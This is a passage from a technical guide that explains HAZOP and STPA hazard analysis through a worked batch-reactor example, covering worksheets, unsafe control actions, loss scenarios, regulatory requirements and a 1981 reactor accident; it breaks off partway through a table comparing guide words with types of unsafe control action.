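IEC gives seven basic guide words and four more for time and sequence. The meanings below are IEC's, slightly shortened, and the examples are from the reactor.

| Guide word | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No (or not) | Complete negation of the intent | No water reaches the condenser |
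| More | Quantitative increase | Catalyst enters at 5 kg a minute |
| Less | Quantitative decrease | Only 120 litres of water a minute flow |
| As well as | Qualitative change or increase | Water gets into the catalyst |
| Part of | Qualitative change or decrease | The catalyst lacks an ingredient |
| Reverse | Logical opposite of the intent | Reactor contents flow back up the catalyst line |
| Other than | Complete substitution | Someone connects the wrong chemical |
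| Early | Relative to clock time | The catalyst valve opens a minute too soon |
| Late | Relative to clock time | Water starts a minute after it should |
| Before | Relating to order or sequence | The water stops before the reaction has finished |
| After | Relating to order or sequence | The water valve opens after the catalyst valve |

The guide words can overlap. If the water is a minute late, it may also arrive after the catalyst, so the team can find the same problem using either "late" or "after". This does no harm if the team records the overlap. Analysts have to reinterpret the guide words for software, which has no flow or temperature.

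Combining the guide words with parameters produces a lot of work. With four parameters (flow, temperature, pressure and composition), the eleven words give 44 pairs for each node, most of which are useless. For the cooling-water line, a leader might keep eight pairs for flow (no, more, less, reverse, early, late, before and after), two each for temperature and pressure (more and less), and three for composition (as well as, part of and other than). That leaves 15 pairs, or 30 for the two nodes. If a batch has five stages and the team checks each pair at every stage, it has 150 deviations to consider. With three possible causes for each, the team has 450 causes to discuss for only two pipes.

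The leader normally strikes out meaningless pairs of guide words and parameters before the meetings. Primatech regards this as standard practice but says that the team should be free to suggest other pairs, and that US regulators may cite a company that doesn't allow this. The team can take one parameter through all the guide words, or one guide word through all the parameters, and should in principle get the same results.

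### A worksheet for the reactor

The team follows the consequences of each deviation as far as they go, including into other nodes, before it considers the safeguards. Wu and Lind note that teams normally assume at this stage that active protection, such as an automatic shutdown, fails. If a team starts with the safeguards, it may write "alarm sounds, operator responds" as the consequence and never consider what happens if the operator does not respond.

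The reactor team might record the following:

| Node and deviation | Causes | Consequences | Existing safeguards | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling water: no flow | Water main fails; valve sticks shut; computer commands valve shut during the reaction | Vapour stops condensing; pressure rises until the relief valve discharges toxic contents into the air | Relief valve protects the vessel, but not people nearby; operator can stop the process, but only through the computer | Instrument engineer: propose a flow switch that closes the catalyst valve without using the computer. Process engineer: find out whether this stops the reaction in time |
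| Cooling water: less flow | Condenser partly blocked; low pressure in the main; valve opens only partway | Reactor produces heat faster than the condenser removes it, although water is still flowing | Operator may notice on the display | Process engineer: calculate the lowest safe flow and use it to set the switch |
| Cooling water: late | Valve responds slowly; program opens the catalyst valve first | Reaction starts without cooling | None | Instrument engineer: keep the catalyst valve shut until the measured water flow is high enough |
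| Cooling water: reverse temperature | Not meaningful, because temperature has no direction | – | – | – |
| Catalyst: more flow | Valve opens too far or sticks open; program repeats the dose after a restart | Reaction produces more heat than the condenser can remove, even at full water flow | Relief valve, with the same toxic release | Process engineer: consider a supply vessel that holds only one dose, and a narrow section of pipe to limit the flow |
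| Catalyst: reverse flow | Reactor pressure exceeds supply pressure while the catalyst valve is open | Reacting mixture enters the supply vessel, which has no cooling | None on the drawing | Process engineer: compare the two pressures and decide whether the line needs a non-return valve |

The first row includes a question for the process engineer because closing the catalyst valve may not be enough. A reaction does not use up its catalyst, so any catalyst already in the reactor will keep speeding up the reaction. If the engineer finds that the reaction would still run away, the team needs another remedy, such as emergency cooling or a chemical that stops the reaction.

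The third row specifies the measured flow because the computer's command to the water valve doesn't show whether water is flowing. The valve may be stuck, or the main may be empty.

Several of the actions are investigations rather than solutions. The New South Wales Department of Planning advises teams not to spend the meeting solving problems, because the meeting's main purpose is to find them. But if a remedy is obvious, it seems wasteful not to write it down.

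After the last node, the team considers the drawing as a whole, to find problems they might miss by looking at each pipe separately. The New South Wales Department of Planning has a separate list of prompts for this step, including start-up, interlocks, toxicity and breakdown of services. For the reactor, a power cut could stop the water pumps and the computer at the same time. The team would need to know whether the catalyst valve then closes by itself or stays where it was.

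### When to stop asking why

Any cause has causes of its own. For example, the water stopped because the valve closed, the valve closed because the computer sent it a signal to close, and the computer sent the signal because a sensor gave a false reading. The team can sensibly stop tracing causes when going further would no longer change the safeguards.

"Valve shut" is too early to stop looking for causes, because the right safeguard depends on why the valve shut. A second valve in parallel would help if the first one stuck, but the same wrong command might shut both. However, the team need not establish why a pump bearing wore out if the flow switch protects against every kind of pump failure. IEC suggests a separate FMEA where the exact way a component fails matters.

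Teams also drop causes that seem too unlikely. This is reasonable for a pump that the company has used for decades, but it is safer to keep the row for a new control program because nobody has a usable failure rate for it.

### Closing the actions

A HAZOP makes a plant safer only if someone acts on its recommendations. The leaders of the North Sea studies tried to make clear why the team had raised each recommendation, what it covered, where it applied, who was responsible and when the answer was due. The Danish distillation team learned why this clarity matters when an ambiguous action left the kettle's bottom valve able to open by itself.

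An action may end in a decision to do nothing, if the reasons are recorded. In the example study from the New South Wales Department of Planning, the team worried that the refinery's condenser could lose its cooling water. It asked an engineer to look into a backup water supply, a temperature sensor on the vent and a different layout for the water pipes. Later analysis found that the sensor and new pipework were sufficient and the backup supply was not justified, and the report includes this result.

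Changes can create new hazards. For example, the reactor's flow switch might close the catalyst valve mid-dose and leave the operator unsure how much catalyst had gone in. Primatech reports that under the 2016 standard, teams should re-examine a finished node if a change elsewhere makes this necessary. The standard also calls for the leader and a management representative, preferably the manager who began the study, to sign the final report.

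### Batch operation and operating procedures

The intent of a pipe stays much the same for months in a continuous plant, but changes from one stage to the next in a batch plant. The reactor's catalyst line should carry 2 kg a minute during dosing and nothing at any other time, so a small leak through the valve before dosing begins is a deviation, even though a larger flow a few minutes later is intended. The team therefore has to go through the nodes stage by stage. The New South Wales Department of Planning strongly recommends a leader with experience of batch HAZOPs.

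People also do more of the work in a batch plant, so the team treats each step of the written procedure as a node and applies the guide words to the operator's action. "No" means the operator omits the step, "part of" means the operator only partly completes it, and "other than" means the operator does something else, such as opening the wrong valve.

Suppose maintenance staff close a hand valve to shut off the reactor's cooling water. Step 3 of the start-up procedure requires the operator to reopen the valve before starting the batch.

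| Step and deviation | Causes | Consequences | Existing safeguards | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 3, open hand valve: no (step omitted) | Operator thinks the previous shift did it; display shows the automatic valve open, so the operator assumes that water is flowing | Batch starts without cooling | Written procedure only | Instrument engineer: show the measured water flow on the display. Operations: add the hand valve to the form that maintenance staff sign when they finish |

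The row above gives two reasons why a careful operator might skip the step, and both suggest something to change. Writing "operator error" in the causes column instead would have led to little except more training.

The 2016 standard adds an example of a HAZOP on a procedure for sounding the horn in a railway yard. Primatech considers this example a poor model because it confuses guide words with deviations. Primatech prefers the batch procedure example that IEC kept from the 2001 edition.

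### How much work it takes

Swann and Preston estimated in *Twenty-five Years of HAZOPs* (1995) that a medium-sized chemical plant, with about 1,200 pieces of equipment and piping, would need about 40 meetings. That comes to 30 items a meeting. Younes gives more recent figures for the four North Sea studies:

| Installation | Years | P&IDs | Nodes | Meeting days | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
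| Land terminal | 2009–10 | 292 | 372 | 90 | 1,680 |
| Platform A | 2010–11 | 146 | 197 | 73 | 376 |
| Platform B | 2012 | 110 | 70 | 53 | 395 |
| Platform C | 2013–14 | 126 | 105 | 63 | 646 |
| Total | | 674 | 744 | 279 | 3,097 |

With a core team of at least five, 279 days of meetings take about 1,400 person-days, not counting specialists, preparation and follow-up. The number of drawings is a better guide to how long a study will take than the number of nodes. All three platform teams covered about two drawings a day, but between 1.3 and 2.7 nodes, probably because the leaders divided the drawings differently. The terminal team covered just over three drawings a day.

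Leaders strike out meaningless pairs to leave more time for the others. At six and a half hours a day, the teams would have had a little over three minutes for each pair if each of the 744 nodes had 44 pairs, and almost ten minutes if each had 15.

### What a reviewer can see in the record

Someone who wasn't at the meetings can learn a good deal about a study from its worksheets, especially if the recorder wrote down every deviation and not just those that led to an action. The refinery minutes from the New South Wales Department of Planning are good practice for a reviewer because they contain several of the usual faults. The department offers them only to show how to fill in the forms, so it would be unfair to judge them as a real study.

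A node's intent can be too vague. For example, if the first node is "Product feed line" with no flow rate, and the first deviation is high flow, the reader cannot tell how high that is.

Copying an entry from one row to another can hide a hazard. In the minutes, the entry for low flow is that the plant can cope and that it is "Not a problem". The entry for zero flow is only "As above". But if the feed stops altogether and the liquid falls too low, the heater tubes can overheat, as noted in a recommendation elsewhere in the same report.

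The team considers a loss of cooling water twice and reaches conflicting conclusions. In the row for the distillation column, the consequence is "No adverse effect", because the condenser vent would relieve the pressure. In the row for the condenser, the consequence is excess pressure, with three possible remedies. The first row also omits what would come out of the vent, presumably kerosene vapour.

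"Flow controller fault" and "Level controller fault" appear as complete causes, with no explanation of what went wrong with the controller. A controller may have a broken circuit, a false reading from its sensor or a wrong setting typed in. An extra alarm on the same sensor would help with a broken circuit but not with a false reading. "Control failure" is a particularly poor entry for a plant like the small reactor, where one computer operates both valves.

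A single fault can cause a deviation and also disable the safeguard against it. In the refinery study, the team considered a low liquid level caused by a faulty level controller. It recommended a low-level alarm but said the alarm need not be independent of the controller, so one fault could both lower the level and silence the alarm. The team accepted this because it thought a low level was harmless. That may be right, but the same arrangement would be dangerous on the reactor. Similarly, an operator's display that gets its data from the control computer is not a separate safeguard against a fault in that computer. Some companies test the independence of safeguards more strictly in a layer-of-protection analysis, which also quantifies the safeguards.

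The refinery's instrument engineer attended only part of the time, yet is responsible, alone or jointly, for eight of the 13 recommendations. A reviewer would compare the attendance list with the nodes studied each day and ask who answered the questions about instruments when that engineer was away.

**Fatigue** is harder to see. The New South Wales Department of Planning recommends half-day sessions for studies that last several days, because the work becomes tedious. The North Sea teams worked six to seven hours a day, three days a week, with a break about every 90 minutes, and Younes reports that they did not tire. Neither source gives measurements, and Younes's own company ran the schedule he describes. A reviewer can at least check whether the entries get shorter, or the recommendations fewer, towards the end of each day. At the land terminal, ABB changed the whole leading team every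 few weeks, which kept people fresh and let each new leader inspect the previous leader's work.

Reviewing a study's findings can introduce new errors. After the North Sea studies, a panel that included people from the company reviewed the most serious findings and usually moved most or all of the "intolerable" ones to a lower category. Younes attributes this to the original teams' caution. That may well be right, but the company also saves money when a risk is moved down, so readers should expect a written reason for each change.

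### HAZOP in law

IEC's standards are recommendations, so a company can ignore IEC 61882 unless a law, regulator or contract requires it. The European standards body CENELEC adopted the text unchanged as *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016). Its members in more than 30 countries had to publish or endorse it as a national standard, but companies still did not have to use HAZOP.

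In New South Wales, the planning authority can make a HAZOP a condition of permission to build a hazardous plant. The developer then typically has to submit the HAZOP leader's name for approval before the study begins.

In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, a federal regulation available online in the eCFR. With some exceptions, it applies to processes that involve more than a set quantity of certain listed chemicals, or 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) or more of flammable gases or liquids. Whether it would apply to the small reactor depends on which chemicals the plant holds and how much of them.

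An employer under the rule must carry out a "process hazard analysis" but does not have to use HAZOP. The employer may instead use what-if analysis, checklists, a combination of the two, FMEA, fault trees or "an appropriate equivalent methodology". An employer who wanted to use STPA alone would have to rely on that last phrase. The Environmental Protection Agency has a parallel rule, which J. J. Keller Compliance Network reproduces in *Process hazard analysis*. That rule also lists HAZOP, and employers can use an analysis they have already done for OSHA as their initial analysis under it.

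The OSHA rule requires more than a completed HAZOP worksheet. The analysis must also cover previous incidents that could have been catastrophic, the location of buildings and equipment, and human factors, all of which a team may miss if it asks only about flow and temperature. The team must include someone who knows the specific process and someone who knows the method. The employer must record how it resolved each recommendation, schedule the work and tell the employees it affects. For a new plant, it must resolve or carry out the recommendations before start-up. A qualified team must update and revalidate the analysis at least every five years, and the employer must keep every version for the life of the process.

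## How to carry out an STPA

Leveson and Thomas divide an STPA into four steps, which produce the hazards, the control structure, the unsafe control actions and the loss scenarios. Every result has a label and a link to an earlier result, so a reader can trace any requirement back to the loss it helps to prevent.

*STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2024) describes a core team of practitioners from several disciplines who do most of the work. An STPA expert guides them, and specialists answer questions when needed. *STPA Guide* (Berger, 2024), a shorter manual from the Finnish research institute VTT, suggests that one practitioner write up the results, which are mostly text, while the others contribute ideas and check the text afterwards. Berger found that writing as a group could be slow, but still recommends meeting in person for the first two steps.

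### Step 1: losses, hazards and constraints

The stakeholders choose the losses. For the small reactor, Thomas names death from toxic exposure and economic loss. Leveson and Thomas advise against mentioning a cause in a loss, and the reactor shows why. If the vessel burst and a piece of metal killed the operator, that would not be a death from toxic exposure. Slightly wider wording solves this:

- L-1: Death or injury.
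- L-2: Economic loss.
- H-1: The plant releases toxic chemicals (L-1, L-2).
- H-2: The plant cannot make its product (L-2).

Each hazard consists of the system, a condition it should never be in, and a link to one or more losses. Leveson and Thomas suggest combining hazards if there are more than about seven to ten. They also advise against using the word "unsafe" in a hazard, because the hazards are supposed to define what "unsafe" means.

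The analysts then turn each hazard into a safety constraint by reversing it. They can add constraints on what must happen if the hazard occurs anyway:

- SC-1: The plant must not release toxic chemicals (H-1).
- SC-2: If the plant releases toxic chemicals, someone or something must detect the release and protect the people nearby (H-1).
- SC-3: The plant must be able to make its product (H-2).

None of these constraints specifies a device, because choosing one now could rule out a better solution. But SC-2 already points to the lack of protection for people nearby when the relief valve opens, a problem that also came up in the HAZOP.

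The analysts may also split a hazard into more specific ones by asking what someone has to control to prevent it. H-1 could happen because the reaction produces heat faster than the condenser removes it, or because a pipe leaks at normal pressure. The rest of this example deals with overheating.

Berger recommends listing the operating conditions during this step. For the reactor, they might include dosing, the reaction after dosing, cooling down, a restart after a power cut, and the first batch after maintenance. Leveson and Thomas leave such conditions until the third step. Listing them early seems better, because an analyst who has not thought of a power cut will not ask which commands are dangerous after one.

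### Step 2: the control structure

In the control structure, each controller appears above whatever it has authority over. Arrows pointing down are commands, and arrows pointing up are feedback. The reactor has three levels of controllers above the valves, the vessel and the condenser:

| Controller | Controls | Commands | Feedback it gets | What it needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant management | Operator | Production schedule; operating procedure; permission to restart after maintenance | Batch reports; reports of faults | Whether the plant is fit to run |
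| Operator | Control computer | Start process; stop process | Status display | Whether the batch is going normally |
| Control computer | Catalyst valve and cooling-water valve | Open or close each valve | Alarm signals from the plant | Whether water is flowing; how much catalyst has entered; whether the reaction is over |

The operator, the computer and their commands come from Thomas's exercise. Plant management and the details of the feedback are additions for this example.

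Leveson and Thomas derive the feedback each controller needs from its responsibilities. The computer is responsible for cooling the reaction, so it needs a measurement of the water flow. If the designers have given it only alarm signals and a record of its own last commands, the analysts have found a gap before examining any unsafe commands.

An arrow means that a controller can give a command, but the command may not be carried out. For example, the operator might ignore the production schedule, or a valve might stick.

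Commands and feedback can be hard to tell apart because both can make someone act. Leveson and Thomas distinguish them by authority. A pilot who declares an emergency makes air traffic control respond but has no authority over it, so the declaration is feedback. Leveson and Thomas add that confusing the two usually does little harm. If the analysts draw a command as feedback, they will still ask in the fourth step what happens when it is late or missing.

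### Step 3: unsafe control actions

The analysts now check each command for unsafe control actions (UCAs). Each UCA must specify a context, because engineers would not include a command that was always dangerous.

The table below covers the computer's four valve commands, with a column for each of the four types of UCA. It assumes that each valve moves only while the computer sends a signal. X is a time that the process engineer has to calculate.

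| Command | Not given | Given | Too early, too late or out of order | Stopped too soon or continued too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open water valve | When catalyst is in the reactor and the water valve is shut (H-1) | With a setting too low for the heat of the reaction (H-1) | More than X seconds after catalyst starts to enter (H-1) | Signal stops before the valve reaches the right setting (H-1) |
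| Close water valve | No hazard found: leaving the water on only wastes water | While the reaction is producing heat (H-1) | At the end of the batch, but before the reactor has cooled (H-1) | Computer means to reduce the flow, but the signal continues until too little water is left (H-1) |
| Open catalyst valve | When the batch is ready and cooling water is flowing (H-2) | When cooling water is not flowing (H-1) | Before the water reaches its required flow (H-1) | Signal continues until catalyst enters too fast (H-1) |
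| Close catalyst valve | When cooling water stops during dosing (H-1) | When the dose is incomplete and nothing is wrong (H-2) | More than X seconds after cooling water stops (H-1) | Signal stops while the valve is still partly open (H-1) |

Thomas's exercise fills 10 of these 16 cells. Of the other six, two matter only for production (H-2), three come from considering how far a valve opens or closes, and one contains no hazard. Writing "no hazard found" and the reason is better than leaving a cell blank, which could also mean that nobody thought about it.

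The last column applies only to commands that continue for some time. If one short message opened a valve fully, the analysts would mark the column "not applicable". In the fourth step, they would treat a valve that stopped halfway as a case where the valve did not carry out the command properly.

The cells are abbreviations. In full, a UCA has five parts:

| Label | Controller | Type | Command | Context | Hazard |
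|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCA-1 | Computer | gives | open catalyst valve | when cooling water is not flowing | H-1 |
| UCA-2 | Computer | does not give | close catalyst valve | when cooling water stops during dosing | H-1 |
| UCA-3 | Computer | gives | close water valve | while the reaction is producing heat | H-1 |
| UCA-4 | Operator | does not give | stop process | when catalyst is entering and cooling water is not flowing | H-1 |
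| UCA-5 | Plant management | gives | permission to restart | when a hand valve in the cooling-water line is still shut after maintenance | H-1 |

The analysts examine human controllers in the same way as the computer. They also reverse each UCA to get a constraint on its controller. For example, UCA-1 becomes "the computer must not open the catalyst valve when cooling water is not flowing".

The analysts keep a UCA on the list even if a safeguard might prevent the harm. An operator might notice the mistake in UCA-1 and stop the process in time, but nobody would deliberately write a program that relied on the operator to do so. Leveson and Thomas also point out that the safeguard may not work or be enough.

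### Finding the contexts

Analysts can use the four types of UCA to decide what to ask about a command, but not which contexts to consider. *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, a doctoral thesis (Thomas, 2013), offers a more systematic way to find these contexts. Analysts choose the conditions that matter for the hazards and list the possible values of each. For every combination of values, they ask whether it would be hazardous to give the command and whether it would be hazardous not to.

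For the command to close the water valve, two conditions with two values each give four rows:

| Catalyst valve | Reaction | Hazardous to close the water valve? | Hazardous not to close it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Producing heat | Yes (H-1) | No |
| Open | Not producing heat | Yes (H-1), because the catalyst will start the reaction | No |
| Closed | Producing heat | Yes (H-1) | No |
| Closed | Not producing heat | No | No |

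As the HAZOP example showed, the reaction can continue after the catalyst valve has closed. The UCAs in Thomas's reactor exercise do not cover this case. They list closing the water valve as unsafe only while the catalyst valve is open, so a programmer who followed them could shut off the water as soon as dosing ended. The exercise is only a teaching example, but an analyst could easily make the same omission on a real plant. Going through every combination makes such omissions less likely.

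A context table can also show situations in which it is unsafe either to give a command or to withhold it. In Thomas's thesis, a computer controls the doors of a train. If there is a fire while the train is moving, opening the doors could let passengers fall out, and keeping them shut could trap passengers with the fire. No rule for the door computer solves this, so the designers have to change something else, for example by letting passengers walk through to the next carriage and making the train brake automatically.

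The controller also needs information about every condition in the table. The reactor's computer, for example, has to detect whether the reaction is still producing heat, so it probably needs a temperature reading as well as a flow measurement.

The tables grow quickly, from 16 rows for four conditions with two values each to 1,024 rows for ten. Thomas suggests starting with broad conditions and using software to generate the larger tables, but acknowledges that neither helps if the analysts leave out a condition that matters. Leveson and Thomas call the four types of UCA "provably complete", but this means only that no fifth type exists.

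### Step 4: loss scenarios

The analysts now explain the UCAs with loss scenarios, and add scenarios in which a good command has no effect or the wrong effect. Each of these reactor scenarios ends with the pressure rising until the relief valve releases toxic chemicals (H-1):

- **S-1, wrong process model (UCA-1).** A power cut stops the computer and the water pumps just before dosing. When the power returns, the computer starts again from the last state it stored, in which water was flowing. The pumps have not restarted, but the computer opens the catalyst valve.
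- **S-2, missing feedback (UCA-4).** As in the HAZOP of the start-up procedure, the hand valve in the cooling-water line is still shut after maintenance. Nothing measures the flow, and the display shows the automatic valve open, so the operator lets the batch continue.
- **S-3, command not carried out (no UCA).** The water supply fails during dosing and sets off an alarm. The computer immediately tells the catalyst valve to close, but dried residue has jammed the valve open.
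- **S-4, flawed control algorithm (UCA-3).** The program closes the water valve as soon as the full dose has entered, because the programmer thought the reaction ended when dosing did. Every sensor and valve works correctly.

S-1 has to include the reason the computer wrongly registers that water is flowing, because designers would fix a stored value, a broken sensor and a delayed signal in different ways.

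The analysts can now write testable requirements. The numbers below are examples, except for 200 litres a minute, which is the lowest flow in the design intent used for the HAZOP.

| Requirement | From | Test |
|---|---|---|
| R-1: The catalyst valve may be open only while a meter in the condenser's water line shows at least 200 litres a minute | S-1, S-2 | Open the automatic water valve, shut the hand valve and start a batch. The catalyst valve must stay shut. Repeat after cutting and restoring the power |
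| R-2: After dosing, the computer must keep at least 200 litres of water a minute flowing until the reactor has been below 40°C for ten minutes | S-4 | In a simulator, finish the dose and hold the reactor at 80°C. The water valve must stay open. Lower the temperature to 35°C. The valve may close only after ten minutes |

A test that only checked the position of the automatic water valve would miss S-2, because the valve is open in that scenario. Neither requirement helps with S-3, since a jammed valve stays open whatever the program does. S-3 needs a change to the equipment, such as a second shut-off valve.

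R-2 comes from S-4, which explains UCA-3, which leads to H-1 and so to L-1. An engineer who later wants to save water by closing the valve sooner can follow these links to see what the ten minutes are for. The links also show which results the team has to reconsider if the plant switches to a different catalyst.

### A more structured way to find scenarios

Berger finds the handbook's instructions for the fourth step rather vague, and practitioners asked Thomas to make the step more like the search for UCAs. In Thomas's newer procedure, the analysts take one UCA and consider four places where the control loop could go wrong. UCA-1, in which the computer opens the catalyst valve without cooling water, gives the following:

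| Where the problem is | General form | For UCA-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | The feedback is right, but the controller gives the unsafe command anyway | The meter shows no flow, but the computer opens the catalyst valve |
| Feedback | The feedback does not show the true situation | No water is flowing, but the computer gets no sign of this |
| Path of the command | The controller does not give the command, but the equipment receives it | The computer sends no signal to open the catalyst valve, but the valve receives one |
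| Controlled process | The equipment does not receive the command, but behaves as if it had | The catalyst valve receives no signal to open, but catalyst enters anyway |

If the UCA is a missing command, the last two rows instead cover cases where the controller gives the command but the equipment does not receive it, or receives it but does not respond.

The only scenario for UCA-1 so far is S-1, a feedback problem, so the other three rows of the table are empty. The team might fill them with three scenarios: the program ignores the flow meter in a test mode, a technician opens the catalyst valve from a local panel, and a worn valve leaks.

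The analysts look for solutions to these broad scenarios before adding detail. They then ask the engineers what could cause each scenario, both with and without a failure, and look for solutions again. To be more thorough, they can go through the controller's responsibilities, rules, beliefs and other inputs one at a time.

Causes that don involve a failure are often harder to find. Thomas uses the Mars Polar Lander to show how to look for them. Suppose the touchdown sensor is working but signals a landing while the lander is still in the air. This happens when the leg shakes hard enough, so the analysts ask the engineers what could shake a leg during the descent. One answer is the unfolding of the legs. The question is a good one, but Thomas already knew the answer when constructing the example.

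*STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios* (Thomas, 2024) reports eight years of trials, in which the procedure always found scenarios that people had overlooked. Thomas also thinks the procedure makes the results less repetitive and less dependent on who does the analysis. However, it has more rules and takes longer to teach. Whether it takes longer to carry out is unclear.

The trials are encouraging but do not show how much of the improvement comes from the procedure. Of the 14 examples that Thomas lists, six are MIT theses, and Thomas is an author of four more. A second look at a system may find something new whatever procedure the analysts use. A fairer test would give another team the same time with the older instructions.

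### Where to draw the boundary, how much detail to include and when to stop

Leveson and Thomas recommend including the parts of the system that its designers can influence. Even a small system can produce a long analysis, so Berger suggests ways to narrow it, such as leaving out maintenance, start-up and shutdown or analysing them separately. This can save a lot of work, but the analysts should check what they would miss. If the reactor team had left out maintenance, it would have missed the closed hand valve in S-2. Analysts who leave something out should record the decision, so that nobody later assumes it was found to be safe.

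The first control structure can be very simple, because Leveson and Thomas need only one controller, one command and one controlled process to begin the third step. They treat the pilots of an aircraft as one "flight crew" at first, and add most sensors and actuators only when they look for scenarios. For the reactor, the computer can be one box if a single program operates both valves. If separate programs operate them, the analysts should eventually draw two boxes, because each program might run as if the other had done its part when it had not.

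Berger suggests describing parts of the system in detail only where this serves the purpose of the analysis. In the reactor, for example, the path of the water-flow signal deserves more detail than the layout of the batch reports.

As in a HAZOP, the analysts have to decide when to stop tracing causes. In the earlier of Thomas's two versions of the structured procedure, they add detail to a broad scenario only if they have not found a solution to it. Suppose the designers fit a mechanical device that keeps the catalyst valve shut unless water is flowing. The analysts then have less reason to list every way the computer could be wrong about whether water is flowing, and can spend that time on how the device might fail.

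The newer version also gives a stopping point within one part of the loop. If a wrong input explains the controller's decision, the analysts record the input and look for its source only when they examine the feedback. This keeps them from describing the same broken sensor under both headings.

### How an STPA goes wrong

Many mistakes are visible in the tables, even to a reader who knows little about the plant. These are some that might appear in an analysis of the reactor:

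| Entry | What is wrong | Better entry |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard: "The cooling-water valve fails" | This is a possible cause of a hazard | The plant releases toxic chemicals |
| UCA: "The computer opens the catalyst valve, causing a toxic release" | It gives the result instead of the context | The computer opens the catalyst valve when cooling water is not flowing |
| UCA: "The computer opens the catalyst valve when it wrongly believes that water is flowing" | It includes one cause and so excludes the others | The computer opens the catalyst valve when cooling water is not flowing |
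| Scenario: "The computer opens the catalyst valve without cooling water because it gives the command at the wrong time" | It repeats the UCA | The computer restarts after a power cut with an old record that water is flowing |
| Scenario: "Flow meter failure" | It names one factor and does not explain what happens | The flow meter sticks at its last reading, so the computer keeps the catalyst valve open after the water stops |

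Analysts who list a component failure as a hazard tend to look for ways the component could break, so they can miss S-4, in which a working water valve closes because the program commands it to. Leveson and Thomas warn that people who know other hazard analysis methods are prone to this mistake. Berger is less strict and allows a hazard to refer to any element of the system, as in "Actuators activate when there are people nearby". That example at least describes a dangerous condition instead of a broken part, and naming an element may be convenient in a narrow study. But naming one also directs attention to that component before the analysts have considered the others.

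A quick way to check whether a UCA is missing its context is to turn it into a rule against what it describes. For example, "the computer opens the catalyst valve, causing a toxic release" becomes "the computer must not open the catalyst valve", which would prevent the plant from producing anything.

Scenarios that merely repeat the UCA are harder to notice because they can be long and sound technical. A reviewer can find them by crossing out everything that already appears in the UCA and checking whether any explanation remains. Leveson and Thomas consider bare lists of causes, such as "flow meter failure", the most common mistake in this step. An analyst who lists one factor at a time ends up with something close to an FMEA and can miss combinations such as S-2, which needs both a closed hand valve and a display that does not show the flow.

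Missing controllers are more serious, because the analysts never ask about their commands. The reactor's control structure omits the maintenance staff, who can shut off the cooling water by hand. They come up in S-2 and UCA-5 only because the HAZOP example had already mentioned the hand valve. To look for such gaps, a reviewer can go through everything on the plant that someone can open, close, switch off or reprogram, and check that whoever can do so appears in the control structure and has at least one command in the UCA tables. Including the maintenance staff would add a new UCA, in which they do not reopen the hand valve before handing the plant back to the operator.

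## Where the two methods differ and how to choose between them

The HAZOP worksheet and the STPA tables for the small reactor overlap a good deal. Both cover a reaction that starts without cooling and a computer that shuts off the water too soon. Both lead to almost the same remedy, which is to keep the catalyst valve shut until a meter shows enough water flowing.

The STPA omits a partly blocked condenser and a reacting mixture that flows back into the catalyst vessel, both of which the HAZOP covers. Only the STPA covers a manager who gives permission to restart too soon. In the HAZOP worksheet, the operator's ability to stop the process is a safeguard, whereas in the STPA, stopping the process is a command that the operator might fail to give.

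Counting the findings would not show which method is better, because the closed hand valve in the STPA came from the HAZOP. We can learn more from the accident on which the example is based.

### The accident

Kletz described the accident in an October 1981 ICI safety newsletter, available from IChemE as *Black Boxes and Accident Investigations*. The reactor belonged to another company, which was in England according to Leveson and Stephanopoulos.

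The control computer was programmed to respond to any fault on the plant by leaving all the controls as they were and sounding an alarm. One day it did so after receiving a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. Catalyst had just gone into the reactor, and the computer had only begun to increase the flow of cooling water to the condenser, so the flow stayed low. The operators checked the gearbox and found that the oil level was normal and the signal was false, but by then the reactor had overheated and its contents had discharged through the relief valve into the air.

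Leveson and Stephanopoulos write that the accident involved no component failures, but they do not mention that the signal was false. The sensor or its wiring had presumably malfunctioned, and a more reliable sensor would have prevented the accident that day. Their main point still holds, though. The computer would have done the same if the oil really had been low, so the dangerous part of the design was the instruction it followed.

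The company had done a study similar to a HAZOP. According to Kletz, the people who carried it out did not really understand how the computer worked and saw it as a "black box" that would do whatever they wanted.

### How each method could have found it

A HAZOP team could have reached this scenario in two ways. It could have considered "less flow" in the cooling-water line just after dosing and asked what might keep the flow low. Or it could have considered "less level" in the gearbox and followed the consequences: the computer sounds an alarm, freezes the controls, and leaves the reactor short of water if the reaction has just begun. Either way, someone had to know about the instruction. The worksheet for the small reactor lists a blocked condenser, low pressure in the main and a valve that opens only partway as causes of "less flow", but it doesn't include any reason why a computer might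 stop opening a valve.

STPA analysts would have come close to identifying the accident almost at once. The UCA table includes what happened, which is that the signal to open the water valve stops before the valve reaches the right setting, and Thomas has a similar entry in the teaching exercise. But the entry does not explain why the signal would stop, and none of the four loss scenarios written for the reactor involves an alarm. STPA analysts would also have treated the computer as a black box if they had drawn it as a box and never asked for its fault instructions.

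A team can prevent an accident without foreseeing how it would begin. Both example analyses contain a safeguard that would probably have done this. If the catalyst valve had stayed shut until water was flowing at 200 litres a minute, the computer would have held the flow at a safe rate, assuming that 200 litres a minute is enough for the whole reaction.

The same instruction could cause a different accident that this safeguard would not prevent. If the alarm came during dosing, the computer would leave the catalyst valve open, and catalyst would keep flowing after the full dose had entered. The STPA table covers failure to close the catalyst valve only when cooling water is lost, not when the dose is complete. The HAZOP team considered other causes of too much catalyst and suggested a supply vessel that holds only one dose. That would limit the harm whatever kept the valve open.

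Anyone who knows how the accident happened can find a place for it in either method's tables, but finding the hazard beforehand was harder. Suppose the plant had 40 alarms and a batch had five stages. A team that checked every alarm at every stage would have had 200 cases to discuss, and might well have lost patience before reaching the gearbox. But the computer had the same instruction for all 40 alarms, so a team that knew the instruction needed to consider only five cases, one for each stage. Either method would then have been good enough, though we can't know whether the team would have thought to ask about the instruction.

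### Guide words and the four types of UCA

Pasman and Rogers call STPA's four questions about each command "HAZOP-like", and most of them do have close equivalents among the guide words.

| Type of UCA | Nearest guide words | Example from the reactor | How well they match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not given | No | Computer does not open the water valve | Closely |
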